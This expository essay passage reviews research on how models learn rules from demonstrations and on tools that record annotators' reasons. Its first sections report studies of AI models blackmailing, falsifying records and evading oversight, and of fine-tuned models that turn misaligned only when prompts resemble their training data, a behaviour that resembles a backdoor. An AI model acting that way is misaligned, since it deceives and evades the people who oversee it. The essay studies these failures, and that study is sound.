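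The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that told Claude, for example, to oppose deception, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the responses. In one, the assistant says that changing performance data would falsify records, and looks for a proper way to object to an unfair comparison. Training on such responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1 per cent.

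Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the extra instructions produced new responses, which could have been better in other ways. An assistant told to be open and to defer to people may act more carefully as well as give better reasons. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since cutting every set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results. A cleaner test would take the better responses and delete only the reasons.

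Their most efficient training data came from conversations in which a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get round oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gives advice. Claude is under no temptation and has no tools to misuse. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as the 85 million tokens that resembled the test. Advice consists largely of reasons, which may be why it transferred to situations where the model had to act.

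But the way the researchers produced the advice supports a broader explanation. Claude drafted the replies and then rewrote them with its constitution at hand. Models trained on the unrevised drafts misbehaved in 19 per cent of runs, compared with about 1 per cent for models trained on the rewritten replies. The drafts were already advice about ethical dilemmas, and presumably already gave reasons. Better reasons might account for the difference, but so might clearer writing or sounder recommendations.

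A wider, automated assessment gave some evidence that the advice taught a more general rule, since the model trained on the advice did better than models trained on either set of temptations, including the larger one. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in many other ways. A good score on cases close to the demonstrations doesn't show which rule a model learned, because every rule that fits the demonstrations would produce a good score.

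Kutasov and colleagues work at Anthropic, which also built the models, the training data and the tests. They say that other developers might get different results, and that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave. The repeat measurements by Baines and colleagues give some outside support to Li and colleagues' main result but don't cover the experiments on Claude.

### The same code for a stated purpose

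A record can also mislead by omitting the purpose of an action. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits an experiment, published in 2025, in which Betley and others fine-tuned language models on programming tasks. In these tasks, the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this pattern emergent misalignment.

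The team made another dataset with the same flawed code, but in this one the user explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that a stated purpose can explain the assistant's behaviour without any bad intention. When no purpose is stated, "write flawed code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people" both fit the examples, and the models' behaviour in other conversations fitted the more general rule.

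A lecturer might keep a folder of deliberately flawed programs that she wrote for her students. If someone later added the programs to a training set without the course description, they would remove the context that makes them harmless. The remaining record of what she did would still be accurate in every detail.

Stating the purpose only partly solved the problem. Dubiński and colleagues asked models trained on the educational version the usual questions, such as what they thought about gender roles, and confirmed that GPT-4.1 almost never gave a misaligned answer. They then reworded the questions to resemble the training data, mentioning that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the request was for legitimate purposes. With this wording, an average of 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, including the claim that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained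 on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the wording alone did not cause them. GPT-4o, an older model, showed no clear effect, with 0.3 per cent of answers misaligned.

Mixing in good examples had a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set that was 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary, helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the usual questions, but to 25 per cent when it was instructed to format its answer like Python code. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, all safe except the fish recipes, which contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a set with one-fifth fish recipes, GPT-4o answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

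Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It shows that test results, like training examples, can be compatible with several rules. Good answers to the usual questions could come from a model that always behaves well or from one that behaves badly only when something in the prompt resembles the bad examples. A developer can tell the two apart only by trying such prompts, which requires knowing or guessing what the bad examples had in common. These experiments were small and artificial, and stating a purpose still prevented nearly all the bad behaviour on ordinary questions.

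### What carries over to human records

Language models or computer programs produced nearly all the demonstrations in these experiments, but the basic problem is the same when people produce them. If the receptionist's log contains only calls from calm relatives and agitated strangers, the same four rules fit it whether she or a model took the calls. The experiments also make it reasonable to expect that accompanying text can change which rule a language model learns from human choices, but they give little idea of how large that change would be.

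One reason is that the explanations in these studies were unusually orderly. Those for Claude's conduct came from one written constitution, repeated and applied across thousands of examples. People's explanations would be messier, because annotators can agree on a verdict while appealing to different principles, and a collection of their reasons might support several rules. Human records also contain lapses, and in the dispatch experiment 164 contrary examples were enough to change what a model did. Those examples were consistent with one another, though, and a tired receptionist's mistakes may not be.

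The purpose of the training also matters. Anthropic wanted Claude to behave well, so the reasons in a transcript only had to favour the right rule, whether or not they had actually produced the response beside them. A clinic that wants a system to judge callers as its receptionist does needs her reasons to be accurate, and the experiments on choice blindness showed that this can't be assumed. Suppose she sincerely says that she answers callers who are relatives, but she has really been responding to tone of voice. A system that learns from her explanation will answer a patient's agitated husband, whom she would have refused.

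A practice call from an agitated relative would test her explanation. If she declines, "tell relatives" is not her rule, whatever reason she gives.

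## Tools that ask annotators to record their context and reasons

The clinic can test the receptionist's explanation against a practice call only if someone has asked her to explain and recorded her answer. Researchers have built annotator transparency tools, which are interfaces or procedures that record the assumptions, reasons, doubts or background behind an annotator's judgement. Some add one box to a labelling screen, and others replace the screen with a long conversation.

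The table sorts them by what they store. In the last column, annotators are marking the receptionist's logged "yes" as fine or wrong.

| Tool | What it stores | What it could supply at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | One account of how the developers made the whole dataset | The question that "fine" answers |
| Highlighted text | The words that support the label | Which recorded fact the annotator relied on |
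| Written rationale | A reason in the annotator's own words | The caller she imagined, or her principle |
| Source of evidence | Which input settled the verdict | Whether the typed question was enough to judge from |
| Personal background | Age, gender, experience and so on | Why groups of annotators differ |
| Discussion log | Messages, revised labels and changed guidelines | Assumptions that come out when a colleague disagrees |
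| Thinking aloud | Whatever she says while deciding | Doubts, and options she dropped |
| Statement of what she attends to | The considerations she looks for in such cases | What she thinks the receptionist should protect |

### What each kind of record can add

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a list of questions for developers who use crowdworkers, covering everything from the wording of the task to the upkeep of the finished dataset. Developers record their exact instructions, what they assumed about annotators, and how they turned individual answers into final labels. This would preserve an instruction such as "assume ordinary circumstances", which is easily lost when the labels are shared without it. In the worked example, the developers of a hypothetical set of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity write that annotators saw each tweet in isolation and probably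 inferred the surrounding conversation. That warning is useful, but developers answer the questions once per dataset, so their answers can't show what any annotator inferred about a particular tweet.

Annotators attach each highlight or written rationale to a single label. Suppose an entry describes a calm man who said he was the patient's brother and asked for her. If an annotator highlights "brother" but not "calm", that is some evidence that she is following the rule "tell relatives" and not "tell calm callers". Highlighting can therefore help distinguish between rules that fit the same examples. It can't supply a missing input, because annotators can't highlight a caller whom the entry doesn't mention.

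A written rationale can reveal an assumption that appears in neither the record nor the rating. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, had workers judge whether web pages suited a search. One page about rescue dogs seemed right for a searcher called Alice, who wanted to adopt a dog. A reviewer lowered its rating, explaining that the site was Australian and Alice was probably looking in the United States, although her request named no country.

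Annotators can also record what evidence they based their judgment on. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) paired 8,444 computer-generated pictures with 21,977 written actions. Three annotators rated how acceptable each action was in its picture, from 1 to 5, and marked whether they had based the rating on the text, the picture or both. In one case, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The picture shows a visibly hot person and a concerned older adult in a public place by day. Annotators rated the action neutral and marked "both", because it sounds risky from the text alone but less so with the picture.

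In 18 per cent of the cases, most annotators found that the text alone settled the matter. That figure depends heavily on the researchers' decision to keep only situations that an image generator could depict. With a similar label at the clinic, the developer would know that an input was missing if annotators kept marking that they could not judge from the typed question.

Personal background may explain why annotators disagree. Datasets such as DICES, PRISM and POPQUORN record facts like each annotator's age, gender and nationality. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, object that a fixed profile doesn't show which part of a person's background mattered to a given judgement. They propose "reflexive annotating", in which workers identify what mattered in each case. Demographic facts can also miss the relevant experience altogether. Díaz and colleagues describe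 a project on tweets with images by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community labelled the tweets significantly differently from trained graduate students of social work. Presumably the local annotators recognised language and events that the students did not, so the groups differed partly in how much situational context they had.

Discussion can reveal assumptions that annotators haven't noticed they are making, as the chat room in *Judgment Sieve* seems to have done. In a project that runs until December 2027, the University of Stuttgart is developing a tool in which pairs of annotators label the same text separately, then discuss any disagreement in a chat window. They may revise their labels, and experts handle any remaining disagreements. The software saves the messages, the revisions and every change to the guidelines.

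Thinking aloud means saying whatever comes to mind while working on a case. Researchers who use the method usually tell people not to explain themselves, because explaining is an extra task that may change how they think. Thinking aloud could capture a passing doubt ("what if it's her ex?") that an annotator would leave out of a tidy reason written afterwards. But somebody has to transcribe and interpret the recordings, and an annotator who reaches a judgement all at once may have nothing to say.

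### Statements of what a person attends to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collect people's values, which are more general than reasons for single verdicts. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, if those things matter to her beyond their practical use. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for intimacy. Only the quiet counts towards a value, because she needs the restaurant to be open for purely practical reasons.

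People tend to answer with slogans when asked about their values, so the researchers had GPT-4 interview them. Each participant considered how a chatbot should reply to a contentious request, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Participants answered questions about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to, and GPT-4 then drafted a "values card" with a title, a summary and a short list. The format can separate different meanings of a word like "honesty" into one card about matching claims to evidence, another about how a listener might misunderstand, and a third about whether one's words feel true to oneself.

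Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress. These judgements form a "moral graph", a collection of triples (context, card 1, card 2) in which people considered card 2 wiser than card 1 in that context. The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. If one participant prefers card A to card B, and another prefers card D to card A, D gains from both judgements, although the first participant never saw D.

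The cards could record what a person was trying to honour, which is part of the internal state that a verdict omits. Unlike a bare label, each arrow also has a context attached that limits where the judgement applies. The graph, however, is meant to find the wisest values in a population, so a clinic that wanted to copy one receptionist would need her cards rather than the graph's winning values.

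### Whether the tools record more

It helps to ask separately whether a tool records more of annotators' context and reasons, whether it improves the labels, and whether a model trained on the result generalises better to cases unlike its examples. A tool may record more without improving the labels, and a model may still learn the wrong rule from better labels. Most of the evidence is about whether tools record more.

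Arzberger and colleagues had 30 crowdworkers rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. The workers then highlighted passages, tagged them with aspects of their own identity, such as gender or class, and explained how these had shaped their view. Five also gave hour-long interviews.

The answers included much that a rating would have left out. One woman wrote that the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took the same phrase to mean she was not pretty enough. Some workers admitted they tended to overlook the needs of disabled people or had difficulty relating to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

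The records also had gaps. One worker highlighted the word "exclusive" and wrote only that the text used it. Another didn't record that she approved of a passage, and said in her interview that she had thought this was obvious. A third complained that the beauty advertisement excluded people on low incomes but tagged the complaint "gender", so a developer who stored only the tags would have got her reason wrong.

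All the workers used the tool, so the study can't show how they would have explained themselves with a plain text box. The researchers had also put many cues about discrimination in the texts, and their prompt, "How did my social identity shape this perception?", is worded as if it did.

In a larger experiment, people agreed more on their labels than on their reasons. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) asked 332 people to judge ten film reviews as positive or negative and, in most versions of the task, to highlight the words that supported their answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for the labels was never below 0.8 and was exactly 1 on six of the reviews, but it was around 0.3 for the highlighted words.

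Six different wordings of the instructions made little difference to how much people selected, but the way they selected text with the mouse mattered more. People who could drag across a phrase typically selected about 12 per cent of the words, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had to click each word. The first group would mark "worst movie I have seen" where the second marked "worst movie". When the instructions asked for words and not phrases, people tended to mark only "worst".

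Low agreement on highlights need not be a fault, since there can be many good reasons for calling a review hostile and two readers can choose different ones. But it means that the highlights of one or two annotators are a small sample of the possible reasons. Sullivan and colleagues also had some participants mark words that pointed towards the opposite label, and these participants typically found another 4 per cent or so. The clinic could similarly ask an annotator who marks "Yes, she's here" as fine to add what might count against it, which would show whether the annotator had considered that the caller might be dangerous.

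Simpler questions seem to get more consistent answers. Park and colleagues' annotators, who chose between text, picture and both, reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.71. In Klingefjord and colleagues' trial with 500 Americans and three contentious requests, 97 per cent of participants arrived at a values card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. These figures show that people accepted the cards, but people can accept a description of how they choose because it is flattering, even if it is inaccurate.

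### Whether the labels improve

The best evidence on labels comes from web search. Kutlu and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgements of 700 web pages, using five workers per page in each of three procedures. In the first, workers only rated a page's relevance. In the second, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. In the third, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt, and other workers reviewed them. The researchers treated ratings from an established research collection as correct. The table shows how often the workers matched those ratings on whether a page was relevant at all.

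| Procedure | Smallest team | Five workers, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% (one worker) | 84% |
| Rating and excerpt | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Rating and excerpt, then review | 85% (one worker, one reviewer) | 96% |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated the gain from 65 to 80 per cent, so it did not come from anything the excerpts contained. Having to find a supporting passage may have made workers read more carefully. It may also have driven careless workers away, since both tasks paid five cents and the one with excerpts looked like more work. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay could have affected who stayed and how they worked. If careless workers simply left, the result is not evidence that giving reasons improves anyone's judgement, though a developer who only wants accurate ratings may not mind which explanation is right.

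The excerpts helped reviewers, who corrected 82 per cent of the first worker's mistakes and introduced no new ones. One worker had rated a page "definitely not relevant" but pasted in a passage listing dogs for adoption, so the reviewer could see that the rating was probably a slip. Excerpts might also help reviewers correct a moral label when the annotator has misread the case or clicked the wrong button.

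Moral datasets have no comparable answer key, so researchers often measure agreement between annotators instead. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) worked closely with seven raters on comments drawn from 11,973 online posts. The raters helped to define qualities such as compassion, respect and moral outrage, and met to discuss their labels. The researchers cite agreement between the raters as evidence for the method. Agreement is useful if it means that the raters understood the question in the same way, but it can also rise because one persuasive rater convinced the others of a mistaken view.

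Giving reasons can also make a judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The preferences of students who only rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, and then change their minds to fit.

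The two results are compatible. A web page's relevance depends largely on sentences that a worker can find and copy, so looking for them helps her do the job well. The taste of jam depends on things that most people can't name, and looking for reasons distracts people from them. Moral cases can be of either kind. An annotator asked to justify a verdict on a long story may notice a promise she had skimmed over. But if the receptionist has to justify herself while the caller waits, she may start to rely on his claim to be a relative and stop listening to how he sounds.

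As a precaution, a tool can record an annotator's verdict before asking for the reason, and keep the original if the annotator changes it. In Arzberger and colleagues' study, workers rated the texts before explaining their ratings. One worker called a job advertisement "very fair" and then, while explaining, noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who are perfectly fluent. Keeping both answers preserves the worker's first reaction as well as her view on reflection. The precaution becomes less effective with repetition, though, because annotators who expect to be asked for reasons may start preparing them before they decide.

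Park and colleagues' interface prompted annotators to confirm their rating when it differed from a model's prediction by at least one point. Annotators did so for 5,284 actions and changed the rating for 366 of them, or about 7 per cent. The figures do not show whether the new ratings were better.

### Whether a model learns a better rule

Highlighting began as a way to help models learn. A label applies to a whole text, so the model has to work out which words the label depends on, and a highlight narrows the possibilities. However, Sullivan and colleagues report that in many studies, training on existing collections of highlights made models worse, helped only marginally, or helped only with secondary goals such as the quality of explanations.

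*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to material closer to ethics. Their dataset contains 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments from politicians' Instagram pages, half of them offensive. Expert annotators labelled the moral concerns in each comment, such as harm, fairness or loyalty, and marked the words that justified each label.

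The models were versions of BERT, a type of language model that gives each word an "attention" weight when it combines them. Ordinary training penalises wrong labels. Vargas and colleagues added a second penalty for attending to different words from the annotator:

total loss = classification loss + α × attention loss

The attention loss is the average squared difference between the model's attention weights and the annotator's marks, which are 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. The number α sets how much this loss counts. The loss applies only to comments that have both moral content and marked words.

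BERTimbau, a model built for Portuguese, improved its accuracy at detecting hate speech from 90.3 to 91.1 per cent. The test set was a tenth of the data, or 700 comments, so the model classified about six more comments correctly. Its accuracy on the moral categories rose from 72.0 to 72.3 per cent. A multilingual version of BERT did poorly throughout, and its accuracy on the moral categories fell from 27.0 to 21.1 per cent.

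The words BERTimbau relied on came to match the annotators' marks more closely. It is less clear whether its decisions depended more on those words. On the hate-speech task, deleting them lowered the model's confidence by slightly less than before (0.153 against 0.173), although the words alone came closer to reproducing its prediction. More importantly for generalisation, the test comments came from the same collection as the training comments, so a model could score well on them with a rule that would fail on another website.

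Two other studies offer indirect evidence. Russo and colleagues brought models closer to the spread of human verdicts by putting values from people's written reasons in prompts, but they did not train on those values. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons produced large gains in situations unlike the training examples, but Claude had written those reasons.

None of these studies trained a model on people's own reasons for their moral verdicts and then tested it on cases where the rules that fit those verdicts give different answers. Such a test would need a dataset like the clinic's log, in which every caller is either a calm relative or an agitated stranger. One model would train on the verdicts alone and another on the verdicts with the annotators' reasons, and both would then be tested on calm strangers and agitated relatives whom the same annotators had judged separately. A third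 model should train on extra verdicts instead of reasons, as many as annotators could give in the same time. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, labels with highlights took about two and a half times as long as labels alone, so 1,000 explained verdicts should be compared with about 2,500 plain ones. Some of the extra verdicts could be about calm strangers, and a few of these might improve the model more than all the explanations would.

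### Why a recorded reason can mislead

The experiments on choice blindness showed that the reason a person states may not be what produced their verdict. The words annotators highlight to explain a verdict also depend partly on the interface. In Sullivan and colleagues' study, letting people drag the mouse more than doubled the number of words they marked, though it can hardly have changed why they thought a film review was hostile.

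Annotators may also write what they think the developer wants. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which workers tried to judge as the person who set the task would, and a survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers reported having work rejected or going unpaid. Workers who face that risk have good reason to give safe, conventional explanations.

How much it matters whether a stated reason is the real one depends on how it will be used. Kutlu and colleagues' reviewers could use an excerpt to correct a rating even if the excerpt hadn't caused it. A clinic that wants to copy the receptionist's decisions needs her real reason, and it can use practice calls to test the one she gives.

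People also cannot report a cue they never noticed, as with the shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings. A tool can make this worse by requiring an answer. Sullivan and colleagues' participants had to select at least one word before they could continue. Kutlu and colleagues gave workers a set phrase to type when no passage supported their rating. Workers used it in roughly 10 per cent of cases, partly because some pages consisted mostly of pictures. A tool for recording moral judgements could also offer the option "nothing I can point to". Developers could use this answer to decide where to look for tacit judgement, and annotators would have an alternative to making up a reason, though the cue itself would remain unidentified.

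Another difficulty is that a worker can now have a chatbot produce both an answer and its justification in seconds. Kutlu and colleagues hoped, reasonably in 2020, that requiring an excerpt would discourage cheating, since inventing a plausible justification for a random answer would take at least as much effort as doing the task honestly.

Some tools use a model deliberately, as when GPT-4 drafts a participant's values card. Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that the participant supplies the content and can reject the card. Their method also starts from choices she has actually made, which they think makes it harder to claim a value she has never practised. But a fluent card may make her values seem more coherent than they are, and she may approve it for that reason. Keeping the full conversation with the card would let others see which ideas came from her.

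Reasons that a model gives for its own verdicts are not a safe substitute for annotators' reasons. Park and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, explain their ratings of the actions in MM-SCALE. Another model classified the explanations as relying on the text alone or on no clear evidence in 54 to 79 per cent of the cases where people had needed the picture. These percentages are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on only 71.5 per cent of a sample. The researchers therefore also removed the picture and asked for a new rating. The rating often stayed the same, even where the explanation had seemed to depend on the picture.

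### What the tools cost the people who use them

Estimates of how much extra time annotators need to give reasons vary widely. Kutlu and colleagues found that workers who had done at least 20 tasks needed 29 seconds when they had to supply an excerpt and 27 when they didn't, though the gap was wider for beginners. Sullivan and colleagues' participants took two and a half times as long when they had to mark phrases. Inexperience may partly explain this larger increase, since they judged only ten reviews. They also had to mark several phrases, whereas Kutlu and colleagues asked for only one excerpt.

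Reflexive annotating is much slower than ordinary annotation. Arzberger and colleagues' workers took 32 minutes on average to complete the introductory exercises and judge two texts. At £9 an hour, that comes to £2.40 per judgement, compared with five cents for each of Kutlu and colleagues' ratings. Collecting a million judgements this way would be impractical, but a developer could reserve the method for cases on which annotators disagree or say they are unsure.

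Asking annotators about their context and reasons can also distress them. Arzberger and colleagues interviewed one worker who found it upsetting to remember his childhood and another who felt guilty about advantages she had because she was white. Other workers wrote a word or two and moved on, which the researchers interpret as a decision not to put more of themselves into the task. Making the question optional would respect that decision, but the reasons would then come mostly from people who were comfortable giving them. On a question about violent partners, those might not be the people who know most.

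Privacy limits what a developer should store. Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing annotators' personal details can make them identifiable, and an annotator's reasons can reveal more than a profile does. An annotator who writes "My ex-husband found me this way" explains her label well, but she may identify herself to the man she is hiding from. In Arzberger and colleagues' study, one worker was uneasy until she felt assured that the recruitment website would not share her data, while another found it easier to be open because he was alone at his computer. The clinic must also protect the patient's privacy. Giving annotators her file and recordings of calls about her would help them judge the receptionist's answers, but it would tell strangers where she is being treated.

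### The receptionist's calls through two tools

Suppose the clinic has the receptionist annotate her own log of 60 answers and 40 refusals. The clinic starts with a version of the label from MM-SCALE. After each call, she marks whether the typed question, the caller's voice, the patient's file or some combination determined her response. She marks "voice" for 30 of the refusals and "file" for the other 10.

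Her marks suggest that her decisions looked inconsistent only because the log lacked two inputs she was using. The engineers can add the warnings from the file now and start recording calls. In the meantime, a system that has only the typed question should pass these decisions to a person, because the question did not settle any of the refusals.

The marks don't show what the receptionist heard in the 30 voices or what she was trying to achieve. A hurried colleague who refused callers because of the queue would find no option for that on the list. The receptionist may also be wrong that the voice was her reason. Perhaps she was influenced by a warning she had seen in the file that morning and forgotten. The engineers could check by having an actor repeat a worrying caller's words in an ordinary tone. If she still refused, the voice probably wasn't her reason.

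The clinic then tries a chatbot interview like the one Klingefjord and colleagues used. She begins by saying "confidentiality comes first". The chatbot asks about a call she remembers, then drafts a card with two lines: "whether the patient would want this person to know she is here" and "ways of putting them in touch that leave the choice with her". She approves the card.

The card gives a purpose that could not be established from the 40 refusals. It also gives an option that appears nowhere in the log, which is to take the caller's number and let the patient ring back. The woman who speaks through a device pauses before every sentence, but her pauses have no bearing on whether the patient would want to hear from her. A system that followed the card would therefore take her number, while one that imitated the log might refuse her.

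But the card would not help anyone identify the 40 worrying calls, because the typed question gives no clue to what the patient would want. The interview would probably leave out the pause and the hurried speech even if the receptionist had noticed them, because they matter to her only as signs of danger, and the definition of a value excludes anything that is merely a means. The hurried colleague could sincerely approve the same card and keep ending calls whenever a queue formed.

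If the receptionist is uneasy about a certain accent without knowing it, she will mark "voice" in the first tool and say nothing about the accent in the second. To detect her unease, the clinic would have to play her the same request in two accents.
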